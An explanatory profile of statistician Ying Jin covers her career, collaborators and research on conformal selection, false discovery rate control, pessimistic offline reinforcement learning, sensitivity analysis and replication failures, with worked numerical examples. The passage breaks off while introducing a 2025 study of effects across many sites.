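# Ying Jin, statistician: career, collaborators and research

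## Who is Ying Jin, and where has she worked?

Ying Jin is an assistant professor of statistics and data science at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. She joined in July 2025, a year after finishing her doctorate at Stanford University. She develops methods for judging how far to trust a machine-learning model's predictions, and she proves error guarantees that hold whichever model made them. She usually applies these methods to drug discovery, where a laboratory has predictions for thousands of molecules but has money to test only a few. She also studies what happens when people draw conclusions from data collected in one setting and want to use them in another.

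### Education and posts

Jin studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing from 2015 to 2019, earning a BS in mathematics and a BA in economics (finance). She had won a silver medal in the final of China's national mathematics olympiad in 2013. In the CV on her website, she marks two papers from 2020 as work from before her doctorate. One is about symbolic regression, the search for an explicit formula that fits a dataset, and she wrote a Python package to go with it. The other, with Zhaoran Wang among her co-authors, is about Ising models, which describe networks of two-state variables that influence their neighbours. It examines how much statistical accuracy is lost when the computation has to finish in reasonable time.

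Jin moved to Stanford in 2019 for a PhD in statistics, advised by Emmanuel Candès and Dominik Rothenhäusler, and graduated in 2024. Her dissertation, according to Stanford's page on her, is titled *Modern Statistical Methodology for Generalizable and Trustworthy Inference*. She worked with Candès mostly on trust in predictions and with Rothenhäusler mostly on whether findings carry over from one population to another. As a student, she was also a teaching assistant for twelve Stanford courses. Between December 2023 and February 2024 she gave the same talk on "model-free selective inference" at twelve university departments, including one at Wharton, apparently as part of an academic job search.

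The paper that later won her a journal prize belongs to neither line. From June to September 2021, Jin was an intern in LinkedIn's applied research team, where she worked with Shan Ba on online controlled experiments, or A/B tests. A company running an A/B test shows a new version of its product to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The standard estimate of the effect is the difference between the two group averages. It is unbiased but noisy, because users differ widely in how active they are, and those differences can hide a small effect.

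Jin and Ba, in *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021), reduce the noise by predicting away the part of each user's behaviour that has nothing to do with the test. They fit one model, μ₁(x), for the outcome of a user with features x who sees the new version, and another, μ₀(x), for the same kind of user who sees the old one. The features have to be ones that the test cannot affect, such as activity in the weeks before it. The estimate then has three parts:

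effect = average of μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) over all users + average of y − μ₁(x) over the treated users − average of y − μ₀(x) over the control users

Here y is what the user actually did. The last two terms correct the models' systematic errors, so a bad model makes the estimate less precise but not systematically too high or too low. This no longer holds if a flexible model has memorised the same users it is used to predict, because its errors on them will be too small. Jin and Ba therefore use cross-fitting, in which they split the users into groups and predict each group with models trained only on the others. If the models approach the truth as data accumulate, the estimate is efficient, meaning that in large samples no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance.

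They handle both simple counts and ratio metrics, such as clicks per page view. Ratios are harder because the new version may change both the clicks and the page views. On LinkedIn's own data, the method for ratios cut the variance by up to 80% compared with the plain difference in averages, and by up to 30% compared with CUPED, a widely used adjustment based on linear prediction. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of users, an 80% cut has the same effect on precision as having five times as many users. Both figures are maxima from one company's experiments, and the reduction would be much smaller for a metric that past behaviour predicts poorly.

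After Stanford, Jin was a Wojcicki-Troper Postdoctoral Fellow at the Harvard Data Science Initiative from 2024 to 2025. On her website in May 2025, she named José Zubizarreta of Harvard Medical School as her mentor there and said she also worked with Marinka Zitnik. The American Statistical Association's programme entry for Ying Jin (2025) still listed her at Stanford in August of that year, when she had already started at Wharton.

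She has stayed at Wharton since. Her faculty page lists her as an assistant professor and includes Modern Data Mining among her courses. The class covers methods from linear regression to deep learning, which students apply to real data. Her biography for an April 2026 colloquium at Michigan State University, where Jin (2026) presented *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, also lists her as an assistant professor at Wharton.

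### Honours, service and software

The Institute of Mathematical Statistics (IMS) gives the Lawrence D. Brown PhD Student Award for research by doctoral students. IMS (2024) named Jin as one of three recipients for 2025, along with Louis Cammarata of Harvard and George Stepaniants of the California Institute of Technology. The award pays for travel to the IMS annual meeting and includes a speaking slot there. Jin spoke in Nashville on 6 August 2025 about her work with Candès.

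Jin and Ba (2023) published the final version of the LinkedIn paper in *Technometrics*, a journal of statistics for the physical and engineering sciences. The paper received the 2024 Jack Youden Prize for the best expository paper in the journal. The prize reflects how clearly the two explained a practical method more than the depth of the theory behind it. Stanford's statistics department also gave Jin its Ingram Olkin Interdisciplinary Dissertation Award in 2024. The department gives several dissertation awards every summer, and in 2025 each came with $1,000 from the university.

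Most of her earlier prizes were for work in causal inference, the study of how to estimate the effect of a treatment or policy. In 2022 she won a Student Paper Award at the Applied Statistics Symposium of the International Chinese Statistical Association. Jin's *Talks* shows that the winning paper was on sensitivity analysis, a way to calculate how much an estimated effect could change if an unmeasured factor had influenced who received the treatment. She was also runner-up for the Tom Ten Have Award at the American Causal Inference Conference that year. She held a D. E. Shaw Zenith Fellowship in 2021, and the University of Chicago named her a Rising Star in Data Science in 2023.

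Jin has helped run the Online Causal Inference Seminar since September 2021 and was still an organiser in late 2026. The seminar meets on Tuesdays over Zoom, usually with one speaker and an invited discussant, and she has invited speakers and moderated sessions. At the American Statistical Association's August 2026 meeting, she organised and chaired a session on conformal prediction, the family of methods central to her research. She has released code for much of her published work, mostly as packages for the statistical language R. One package, ConfSelect, implements the selection methods from her doctorate. Another, repDiagnosis, helps researchers find out why a repeated study had a different result from the original. She also built a web app that applies the same method for people who do not program. An accompanying public collection contains data sets from pairs of original and replication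 studies.

### Collaborators

Both doctoral advisors are still at Stanford. Candès is known partly for compressed sensing, a theory of how to reconstruct an image or signal from far fewer measurements than engineers had thought necessary. In 2026 Stanford announced that he had won the Shaw Prize in Mathematical Sciences. He and Jin have continued to publish together since she left, including a 2025 paper on AI agents that test scientific hypotheses. Rothenhäusler is an assistant professor who, according to his Stanford page, studies data whose distribution changes from one data set to the next. He and Jin have written together since 2021, and he too helps organise the seminar.

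Zhimei Ren has co-written at least six papers with Jin since 2021. They overlapped at Stanford, where Ren completed a doctorate under Candès in 2021. According to Wharton's page on Zhimei Ren, Ren then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher in Chicago before becoming an assistant professor in what is now also Jin's department. Yu Gui, then a doctoral student at Chicago, worked with them on Conformal Alignment (2024), a method for identifying the trustworthy outputs of a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks). Gui finished the PhD in 2025 and, according to Wharton's page on Yu Gui, is now a postdoctoral researcher at Wharton with Ren and Dylan Small. Gui also won the Brown Award the year after Jin did.

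Jin's work on offline learning, which means learning a decision rule from records of someone else's past decisions, grew out of a collaboration with Zhaoran Wang that began before her PhD. Wang, her co-author on the Ising paper, is an associate professor of industrial engineering and management sciences at Northwestern University. Zhuoran Yang, the third member of the group, is now an assistant professor at Yale. Yang also studied mathematics at Tsinghua, graduating in the year Jin arrived, and has published with her since 2020. Marinka Zitnik, Jin's collaborator from her year at Harvard, is an associate professor of biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, where she investigates machine learning "grounded in knowledge", according to her Kempner Institute page.

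### The statistical ideas behind the work

Distribution-free inference provides statistical guarantees that hold whatever the probability distribution of the data and whatever prediction model is used. Many textbook guarantees instead assume that the data have a particular shape, for instance that errors follow a bell curve. With distribution-free methods, a chemist can have a valid margin of error for a neural network that nobody understands. These methods require the data to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them, new cases included, would not change their joint distribution. If a laboratory draws 1,000 molecules at random from a library and measures 900 of them in random order, the other 100 are exchangeable with those 900. They would not be exchangeable if the laboratory measured the most promising molecules first. The methods also require calibration data, which are cases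 with known outcomes that are not used to train the model. The laboratory might train on 801 of its measured molecules and hold back 99 for calibration.

Conformal prediction turns those 99 into a margin of error. The laboratory runs its trained model on each held-back molecule and sorts the sizes of the errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% guarantee, it takes the 90th smallest, q, and reports for any new molecule the interval from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q. The new molecule's own error, still unknown, brings the total to 100, and under exchangeability it is equally likely to have any rank among them. So the chance that it is among the 90 smallest, and the true value inside the interval, is at least 90 in 100. With n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate α, q is the error ranked (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though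 its larger errors make the intervals wider.

However, the guarantee is an average over all cases, and people rarely act on all of them. If a model gives 90% intervals for 1,000 new molecules, about 100 of the intervals will miss the true value. If the laboratory then tests the 50 molecules that look best, the misses may be concentrated among those 50, because molecules whose activity the model has overestimated are more likely to be chosen. In the abstract for her Nashville talk, published by IMS, Jin identified this with the "winner's curse" of classical statistics and wrote that the share of false leads on such shortlists is typically much higher than the stated error rate.

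The false discovery rate, or FDR, is a better measure for a shortlist. If a procedure selects R cases and V of them are wrong, the FDR is the expected value of V/R, counted as zero when it selects none. If a laboratory keeps its FDR at 10%, inactive molecules make up at most a tenth of its shortlists on average, though a single list of 50 may contain two or nine. A procedure that selects nothing has a perfect FDR, so the rate is of little use without knowing the power, which is the expected share of the truly good cases that the procedure selects. If 200 molecules in a library are active and the shortlist includes 120 of them on average, the power is 60%. Conformal selection, the main product of Jin's doctoral work with Candès, keeps the FDR below a level the user chooses.

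All of this depends on exchangeability, which real projects often violate. The mildest violation Jin studies is covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the relation between features and outcome stays the same. Her example is a set of new drug candidates built on different scaffolds, or molecular cores, from the drugs already on record. The chemistry linking structure to activity is the same, but the new structures are rare in the model's training data. If the laboratory had also switched to a different test of activity, so that the same molecule gave a new reading, the relation would have changed too, and correcting for the mix of molecules would not be enough.

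## How can a shortlist come with a known error rate?

Jin and Candès introduced conformal selection in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022). The user sets a maximum false discovery rate (FDR) and a threshold c that a candidate's outcome must exceed to count as good.

### Why ordinary prediction sets fail

Jin and Candès first tried a simpler approach on a public dataset of 41,127 molecules, about 3% of them active, that a laboratory had screened for activity against HIV. They trained a small neural network, used conformal prediction to give each new molecule a set of plausible labels, and picked every molecule whose set contained only "active". Sets designed to contain the true label 90% of the time did so on average, yet about 80% of the picks were inactive. When the sets were designed to contain it 99% of the time, more than 35% of the picks were still inactive.

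Every set in the test contained either "active" alone or both labels, and a set with both labels cannot be wrong. So every miss was a false pick, meaning an inactive molecule whose set contained only "active". Among 1,000 molecules, 90% sets produce about 100 misses, but only about 30 molecules are active. Even if the model found all 30, 100 of the 130 picks would be false, or 77%. With 99% sets there would be 10 misses and at most 30 correct picks, so at least a quarter of the picks would be false. A higher confidence level helps, but the user cannot know beforehand what share of the picks will be false, because that depends on how rare the active molecules are and how well the model finds them.

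An older remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated error by the number of candidates, which makes any false pick in the list unlikely. But on the HIV data it found far fewer active molecules than conformal selection did.

### How conformal selection works

The method begins by assuming that each candidate is a dud, meaning that its outcome is at or below c, and then looks for evidence against that assumption. Statisticians usually measure such evidence with a p-value, which is small when the data would be surprising if the assumption were true. Here the p-value is

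p = (1 + number of calibration cases with outcome at or below c that score at least as high as the candidate) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration cases and the score is the model's prediction. If hardly any known dud scores as high as the candidate, p is small. This is the slightly modified version that Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, use. The original is more general and breaks ties at random.

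Exchangeability makes the p-value valid because it gives the candidate an equal chance of landing at any position when we rank it with the n calibration cases. The ranking puts the duds first, from highest score to lowest, and the good cases after them. Leaving ties aside, there are n + 1 possible positions, and a candidate that is a dud has position p × (n + 1). So the chance that a candidate is a dud and has a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%.

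This guarantee is weaker than the usual one. A textbook hypothesis concerns something fixed, such as a drug's average effect, and a 5% test rejects it at most 5% of the time when it is true. Whether a molecule is a dud is itself a matter of chance, and the guarantee is that the molecule will both be a dud and have a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Jin and Candès give an example in which more than 9% of the duds have p-values that low. The weaker guarantee is still enough to control the FDR.

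The last step is to decide how small a p-value has to be. Jin and Candès use a rule that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. With m candidates and a target FDR of q, the rule sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q/m, and selects the first k candidates.

Suppose a laboratory has 99 calibration cases, five candidates and a target FDR of 10%:

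| Candidate | Calibration duds scoring at least as high | p-value | Cutoff | Within cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | yes |
| B | 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | yes |
| C | 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 | yes |
| D | 12 | 0.13 | 0.08 | no |
| E | 30 | 0.31 | 0.10 | no |

The laboratory selects A, B and C. If B's p-value had been 0.05, above its own cutoff, B would still be on the list, because the list includes every candidate up to the last one whose p-value meets its cutoff.

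The cutoffs come from an estimate of how many duds are on the list. If the laboratory accepts every candidate with a p-value up to 0.05, each of the five has at most a 5% chance of being a dud that gets through, so the laboratory should expect at most 0.25 duds. That is about 8% of the three candidates selected, which is within the target. To include D, the laboratory would have to accept p-values up to 0.13 and expect up to 0.65 duds among four candidates, or about 16%.

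As with any FDR, the 10% is an average over repeated use and doesn't guarantee anything about A, B and C in particular. If just one of them were a bad pick, a third of this list would be wrong.

All five p-values use the same 99 calibration cases, so they are not independent. If the duds among those cases happen to score unusually low, every p-value will be too small at once. Some kinds of dependence invalidate the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, but it still works when p-values tend to rise and fall together. Stephen Bates and colleagues, including Candès, had proved that conformal p-values behave this way in outlier detection, where the new cases are fully observed. Jin and Candès extended the result to candidates whose outcomes are still unknown. They also gave a separate proof, based on exchangeability, that covers a laboratory drawing its calibration molecules from a fixed library without replacement.

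### Results for drugs and job applicants

In the main test on the HIV data, Jin and Candès used 60% of the molecules for training, 20% for calibration and 20%, about 8,200, as candidates. They repeated the random split 100 times. With the score they recommend, the averages were:

| Target FDR | Measured FDR | Active molecules found | Length of shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 7.9% | 26.5 |
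| 20% | 19.6% | 17.4% | 64.2 |
| 50% | 49.5% | 41.0% | 240 |

The error rates are very close to their targets, but at the 10% level the shortlist leaves out more than nine in ten active molecules. The authors trained the network for only three passes through the data, and a better model might find more. A laboratory with cheap follow-up tests might prefer the 50% target. It would test 240 molecules and find about 120 active ones, whereas 240 molecules chosen at random would include about seven.

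The hiring test was much smaller, using a public dataset of 215 job applicants, with 43 of them as candidates in each of 100 random splits. The method kept the average share of unqualified applicants on the shortlist within targets of 10%, 20% and 50%, and at the two looser targets it found almost all the qualified ones. Applicants counted as qualified if the company had made them an offer, so the test measured how well the shortlist reproduced the company's past decisions, including any bad ones. Jin and Candès also point out that an employer can reverse the method to limit the share of qualified people among those it rejects.

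The threshold c can differ between candidates. In a third test, on 30,060 pairs of drugs and target proteins, the authors required each pair to bind more strongly than 70%, 80% or 90% of the training pairs with the same protein. The FDR again stayed within its target, and power fell as the requirement became stricter.

### When the candidates differ from the calibration cases

All three tests split one dataset at random, which makes the cases exchangeable by design. In practice, chemists may test molecules with a favoured structure first, so those with known outcomes do not represent the rest. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, correct for this when the difference is a covariate shift, meaning that only the mix of molecules has changed. They give each molecule a weight w, which is larger the more common such molecules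 are among the new candidates compared with the calibration cases. The p-value becomes

p = (w of the candidate + total weight of the calibration duds that score higher) / (w of the candidate + total weight of all calibration cases)

If all the weights are 1, this is the same as the earlier formula, apart from ties. In the example above, suppose that candidate C and the four duds that outscore it share a structure that is three times as common among the new molecules as in the calibration data, so each has a weight of 3. If the other 95 calibration cases have a weight of 1, C's p-value is (3 + 12)/(3 + 12 + 95), or about 0.14 instead of 0.05, and C no longer meets its cutoff. The four duds are now stronger evidence against C because the calibration data contained too few molecules with that structure.

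With the weights, the p-values may no longer rise and fall together. One p-value can be small just because the calibration weights are small, and this can push others up. The proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg rule then fails, although the rule is still valid in the limit of very large calibration sets. Jin and Candès therefore compute a separate cutoff for each candidate. They treat the candidate as one more calibration case, recompute the other p-values, and count how many candidates the Benjamini-Hochberg rule would select if this one had a p-value of zero. The larger the count, the looser the candidate's cutoff. A final step, which usually involves a random draw, removes some candidates to make the separate cutoffs consistent with one another. A version without the draw selected nobody in one set of simulations.

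This procedure controls the FDR for any sample size if the weights are correct. Users often have to estimate the weights, and the authors prove that if every estimate is within a factor of γ of the true weight, the FDR is at most about γ² times the target. With a 10% target, weights that are off by up to 20% could therefore raise the FDR to just over 14%. The authors tested the method on the HIV data by making molecules with high predicted activity more likely to enter the calibration set. The FDR stayed at or below the target, apart from random fluctuation, but they used the true weights, so the test was easier than what a laboratory would face. The plain Benjamini-Hochberg rule with weighted p-values also kept the FDR within the target in all their experiments, and they consider it a reasonable choice. The main benefit of the new procedure is a proof that also holds for small samples.

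### Prediction intervals for the selected cases

A chemist with a shortlist may also want to know how strongly each molecule on it is likely to bind. Ordinary 90% intervals are unreliable here too, because the shortlist is not a typical sample. Jin and Ren instead aim for selection-conditional coverage, where a candidate's interval contains the true value with probability at least 90%, given that the candidate was selected.

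Their method, JOMI, calculates the interval from only some of the calibration cases. It swaps each selected candidate with each calibration case in turn. If the selection rule would have picked the calibration case in the candidate's place, JOMI adds that case to a reference set. The candidate and its reference cases have all passed the same selection, so they are still exchangeable, and the usual conformal calculation works within this group. This holds for any selection rule, however complicated, that ignores the order of the calibration cases.

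When a laboratory takes the 50 molecules with the highest scores, the reference set is every calibration molecule that scores above the highest-scoring molecule left off the list. If there are 59 of these, the margin for a 90% interval is the 54th smallest of their prediction errors. A very selective rule may leave too few reference cases, and with fewer than nine, the 90% interval is infinitely wide.

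On the drug–target data, ordinary intervals missed the true values of selected pairs far too often, while JOMI's wider intervals missed at almost exactly the stated rate. But for some selection rules and error measures, the ordinary sets were larger than necessary for the selected cases, and JOMI could give smaller ones.

*Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023), by Bao and colleagues, had already addressed this problem, but it aimed to limit the expected share of selected cases whose intervals miss the true value. Its guarantee is exact for lists of the top scorers but approximate for lists made by conformal selection, where JOMI's is exact. Neither guarantee implies the other. For example, with a single candidate, any ordinary 90% interval limits the expected share of misses to 10%, because a candidate that is not selected counts as no error. But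 when the candidate is selected, the interval may miss much more than 10% of the time.

### Finding more of the good candidates

Conformal p-values can be too conservative, which lowers power. Because the candidate's outcome is unknown, the calculation uses the threshold c in its place, and this can only make a dud's p-value larger. The loss of power depends on the score. In the drug–target test, a score based on the difference between outcome and prediction left the FDR far below its target, so the method could have selected more candidates. The score Jin and Candès recommend treats all duds alike, as the formula above does, and it brought the FDR close to the target. Conservatism explains little of the low power on the HIV data. The measured rate there was 9.6% against a target of 10%, so less conservative p-values could hardly have lengthened the list.

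In *Optimized Conformal Selection*, Bai and Jin (2024) try to recover the lost power from another source. Conformal selection requires the user to fix the model in advance and to keep the calibration cases out of its training. A chemist with 17 models has to guess which will work best, and one with 400 labelled molecules may be able to train on only 250. Running the selection with every model and keeping the longest list can produce too many false selections, because a list can be the longest partly by luck. In Bai and Jin's experiments, this approach exceeded the target FDR by a wide margin.

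Their alternative, OptCS, can reuse data as long as it treats each candidate in the same way as the calibration cases. One version chooses among ready-made models separately for each candidate, using a rule that would pick the same model if the candidate swapped places with any calibration case, so the candidate's p-value is still valid. Given enough data, this version does as well as the best single model. Another version trains on all the labelled cases and adds the candidates to the training data, labelled as duds. That label is correct for every candidate the method needs to guard against, so the guarantee still holds, though the label can weaken the model if there are many more candidates than labelled cases. Each case then gets its score from a model that was not trained on it.

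Bai and Jin tested the first version on five drug datasets of 902 to 17,180 compounds, with up to 17 models for each. Over 500 runs, it had more power than the other methods that kept to the target FDR. In simulations and a test on radiology reports, training on all the data also found more good cases than splitting it. The full version takes more computing time, however. With 400 labelled cases and 100 candidates, it trains 500 models instead of one, which takes minutes for small models but is impractical for large neural networks. For those, Bai and Jin recommend choosing among ready-made models or using a variant that trains only once. OptCS answers the part of the objection about wasted data, but it cannot help when the features contain little information about which molecules are active.

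### Changing the plan along the way

Both versions of OptCS follow a plan that the user sets at the start. *ACS* (Gui, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change the plan during the selection. It builds on the fact that conformal selection can also be described as a process of elimination. The procedure ranks the calibration cases and candidates together and removes them one at a time, starting with the least promising. After each removal, it uses the number of calibration duds left to estimate the share of duds among the remaining candidates. It stops once the estimate is within the target and selects the candidates that are left.

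In the interactive version, the analyst can study the cases already removed, including the known outcomes of the calibration cases among them, and use them to retrain the model or reorder the remaining cases. The guarantee holds because the procedure controls what the analyst can see at each step. A chemist could begin by ranking molecules on predicted binding and later give priority to those that differ from earlier drugs. In Bai and Jin's comparisons, OptCS with full training had more power than the interactive version, so this freedom does not necessarily produce the longest list.

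Testing a list of near-identical molecules is a poor use of a laboratory's budget, since they may all fail for the same reason. *Diversifying Conformal Selections* (2025), by Yash Nair, Jin, James Yang and Candès, also treats selection as a process of elimination. The process can stop at various points without breaking the FDR guarantee, and the remaining candidates may be more varied at some points than at others. The method uses optimal stopping theory, the mathematics of deciding when to stop a process whose future is uncertain, to choose a point where the list is approximately as diverse as possible. Gui and colleagues note that the result is always a subset of the original shortlist, so any extra variety comes from dropping candidates. Their interactive method can sometimes make the list both longer and more varied.

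## What can be learned from data collected under other conditions?

Conformal selection requires calibration cases that resemble the new ones or differ from them only in a way the user can correct for. The available data often don't meet this requirement. A hospital's records show how patients did under the treatments its doctors chose, and a published experiment shows how a treatment worked for the people who took part. Jin has studied how far such data can support conclusions about other decisions or other people.

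### Learning a rule from past decisions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving rewards, often millions of times in a simulator. A hospital cannot let a program experiment on patients, but it may have years of treatment records. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed dataset such as these records.

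Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, studied how good such a rule can be when the dataset has few examples of some actions. They measure a rule by its shortfall, which is the expected reward it loses compared with the best possible rule. For a single decision, the shortfall is the sum of three differences:

- **Spurious correlation:** the chosen action's estimated value minus its true value
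- **Intrinsic uncertainty:** the best action's true value minus its estimated value
- **Optimisation error:** the best action's estimated value minus the chosen action's estimated value

The optimisation error is zero or negative if the program picks the action with the highest estimate. Intrinsic uncertainty averages to zero over many datasets because the truly best action does not depend on the data, but spurious correlation does not average to zero, because the program uses the same data to estimate the actions' values and to choose between them. This is the winner's curse again, and it is worst for actions with few examples.

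Suppose the records show that action A succeeded in 240 of 400 attempts, a mean of 0.60, and action B in 3 of 4, a mean of 0.75. A program that compares only the means picks B. But an action that works half the time has a 31% chance of succeeding in at least three of four attempts, so B's record is weak evidence. Jin and coauthors subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate before comparing them. With a penalty of 1/√n, where n is the number of attempts, A scores 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 and B scores 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, so the program picks A.

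B may still be the better action, in which case the cautious rule misses it. But if every estimate is within its penalty of the truth, the chosen action's true value falls short of the best action's by at most twice the best action's penalty. This is because the chosen action's true value is at least its score, which is at least the best action's score, and the best action's score is at most two penalties below its true value. The shortfall is therefore at most 0.10 if A is best and 1.00 if B is best, though a bound of 1.00 guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. Inferior actions do not affect the bound, however rarely they were tried, although the penalties have to be somewhat larger to hold for many actions at once.

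The authors' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), extends this to a series of decisions in which each action also affects the next situation. It starts with the last decision and works backwards. At each step it estimates every action's value as the immediate reward plus the value of the next situation, then subtracts the penalty. It picks the action with the highest result and uses that result as the situation's value when it moves back a step. Programs that can experiment often add a bonus for uncertainty instead, so that they try actions they know little about.

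To calculate the penalties, Jin and colleagues assume a linear Markov decision process. In this model, what happens next depends only on the current situation and action, and the expected rewards and the chances of each next situation are linear functions of d known features. The penalty is large for combinations of features that are rare in the data. If the data cover the best rule's actions well, the shortfall with K recorded sequences of H decisions each is at most about d^1.5 × H²/√K, leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor. Many earlier proofs assumed data that cover every action in every situation, which real datasets often do not. PEVI is minimax optimal up to factors of d and H, meaning that, apart from those factors, no method can have a smaller shortfall in the worst case.

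The factors can be large, however: with 10 features and 20 decisions, d^1.5 × H² is more than 12,000. Even with a constant of 1, it would take about 400,000 sequences to bring the bound down to 20, the largest possible total reward. The result is more useful for showing which data matter than for estimating how many records a hospital needs. According to Jin's CV, a short version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021, and *Mathematics of Operations Research* later accepted the paper.

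### When some options were rarely tried

The linear model may be wrong, which can be dangerous in medicine. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) does not use that model for problems with one decision per person, such as which treatment to give. The *Annals of Statistics* accepted the paper in 2025.

To estimate how well a new rule would have worked, statisticians look at the people who happened to receive what the rule recommends, and weight each person by one divided by their probability of receiving it. Suppose a trial gave a drug to half of its older patients but to only 1% of its 1,000 younger ones. About ten younger patients received the drug, and each counts as 100. If those ten did well by luck, the rule "treat everyone" will look much better than it is.

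Overlap is the probability that the people who collected the data would take the action a rule recommends. Earlier methods require this probability to be above some minimum for every rule under consideration and every kind of person, a condition called uniform overlap. The trial nearly violates this condition, and many online experiments do violate it because they gradually stop using options that seem poor.

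Jin, Ren, Yang and Wang drop the requirement for every rule except the best one. They subtract from each rule's estimated value a margin for its estimation error, and then choose the rule with the highest result. "Treat everyone" gets a large deduction. "Treat only older patients" gets a small one, because half of the older patients did receive the drug and 99% of the younger ones did not. If this is truly the best rule, the shortage of treated younger patients does no harm. The shortfall is at most about

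complexity of the set of rules × √(estimated variance of the best rule's estimated value)

Complexity matters because a larger, more flexible set of rules offers more chances for one of them to look good by luck. With T people in the data, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if the best rule's actions always had at least some fixed probability of being chosen. The proof required a new inequality for estimation errors, since the weights can be arbitrarily large and each decision in an adaptive experiment depends on earlier results. The authors also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case, and they tested their method in simulations and on 33 real datasets.

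The guarantee requires the user to know the probability with which each action in the data was chosen. A company that ran its own experiment usually knows them, but a hospital whose doctors decided case by case does not, so this method offers it no guarantee. The hospital could use PEVI without the probabilities, but it would have to assume the linear model.

### Allowing for factors nobody measured

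Hospital records may also leave out the reasons for a treatment. Suppose doctors gave a drug only to patients who looked critically ill, and nobody recorded how ill they looked. The treated patients could die sooner than the others even if the drug helped all of them. Statisticians call the missing factor an unmeasured confounder, and no test on the records can rule one out.

Researchers can calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this argument for smoking and lung cancer in 1959. They concluded that a hidden cause of both would need an implausibly strong association with smoking.

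In *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (2021, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023), Jin, Ren and Candès apply this reasoning to individuals, since a drug that works on average may not work for a particular patient. They describe the confounder's strength with a number Γ, the most that knowing the confounder can multiply or divide the odds of treatment based on a patient's records alone. Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding. With Γ = 2, a patient whose records suggest a 50% chance of treatment may really have had a chance of anything from 33% to 67%.

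To judge the effect on a treated patient, the authors predict how that patient would have done without treatment, using untreated patients as calibration cases. They use weights to correct for measured differences between the two groups, as in the weighted p-values for drug candidates. A hidden confounder could make each weight wrong by a factor of up to Γ in either direction, so they assume the worst combination, in which the cases the model predicted well get small weights and those it predicted badly get large ones. With 99 calibration cases, equally weighted before this adjustment, the margin for a 90% interval rises from the 90th smallest error to the 98th when Γ = 2, and no finite margin is wide enough when Γ = 4.

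Each person then gets a Γ-value, the smallest Γ at which the interval for their treatment effect includes zero. Jin and colleagues calculated it for students in a study of whether a programme to change their mindset improved academic performance. The Γ-value was above 1.05 for 20% of the students, above 2 for 7.2%, and as high as 5 for a few.

If the true Γ is at most 2, the chance that a student did not benefit and has a Γ-value above 2 is at most 10%. But only 7.2% of students had values that high, so the guarantee alone does not rule out the possibility that none of those students benefited. It limits errors among all students, not among those with high values. Conformal selection solves this problem for shortlists, but here the authors left groups of selected individuals to a companion paper. Users also have to decide what value of Γ is plausible, because they cannot determine it from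 the data.

### Why a repeated study gives a different result

Random assignment removes confounding, but an effect found in one group of people may still be absent in another. In a large psychology project that repeated 100 studies, the organisers judged only 39 of the repeats successful. Researchers often blame such failures on differences between the original participants and the new ones.

Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, test these explanations with data on individual participants. They divide the gap between the original effect and the repeated one into four parts:

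- **Sampling variability:** chance, plus the bias that arises when journals prefer striking results
- **Covariate shift:** differences in measured background characteristics, such as age
- **Mediation shift:** differences in how the treatment affected an intermediate step, such as mood
- **Residual factors:** everything else

To estimate how much of the gap is due to covariate shift, they reweight the participants in the repeated study to match the original group, rerun the analysis and measure how much the gap shrinks. They then match the intermediate step as well.

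One of their three main cases concerns side-to-side eye movements, which are part of a common therapy for post-traumatic stress. In the original study, 82 Dutch students watched a video of a car crash and later read a misleading account of it. Those who had made the eye movements while thinking about the video answered, on average, 1.14 fewer of 15 questions correctly. In a repeat with 120 Californian students, the difference was only 0.09. The second team suspected that depression explained the discrepancy, since over 13% of its participants had moderate or severe scores and none of the Dutch students did. But matching the two groups of students on depression, age, sex and other measures did little or nothing to reduce it. Culture is not a convincing explanation either, because another repeat in the Netherlands also found little or no effect.

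In another case, 69 American students watched either a comedy clip or a nature film and then said what a delayed payment was worth to them. Comedy raised the average by about $3. When a second team repeated the study with 168 students in the United Kingdom, comedy lowered the average by 6 cents, and the team thought the clip had failed to cheer the students up. Matching the two groups of students on reported mood did not reduce the gap between the results. However, chance and publication bias could explain the whole gap if the original study would have been published only with a statistically significant result.

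The last case was less clear. Two studies, with 856 and 1,583 participants, tested whether asking people to judge the accuracy of one headline made them more careful about sharing false news on COVID-19. Measured differences between the groups explained almost none of the gap between the two studies' main results, which compare the effects on sharing true and false headlines. They seemed to explain about half of the gap for each type of headline separately, but the two contributions cancelled out in the comparison, and neither was statistically significant. Three pairs of studies are too few to show how often measured differences matter, and the authors had good data on individuals for only a few more.

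### Predicting the effect at a new site

In *Beyond reweighting* (2025), Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler repeated the test on a much larger scale. Naoki Egami is a political scientist at Columbia University. The three posted a preprint in December 2024, and PNAS published the paper in November 2025. Their data come from Many Labs 1, with 36 sites, and the Pipeline project, with 29 groups of participants. In each project, many laboratories ran the same social-science experiments. Together the projects provided 680 studies of 25 hypotheses.

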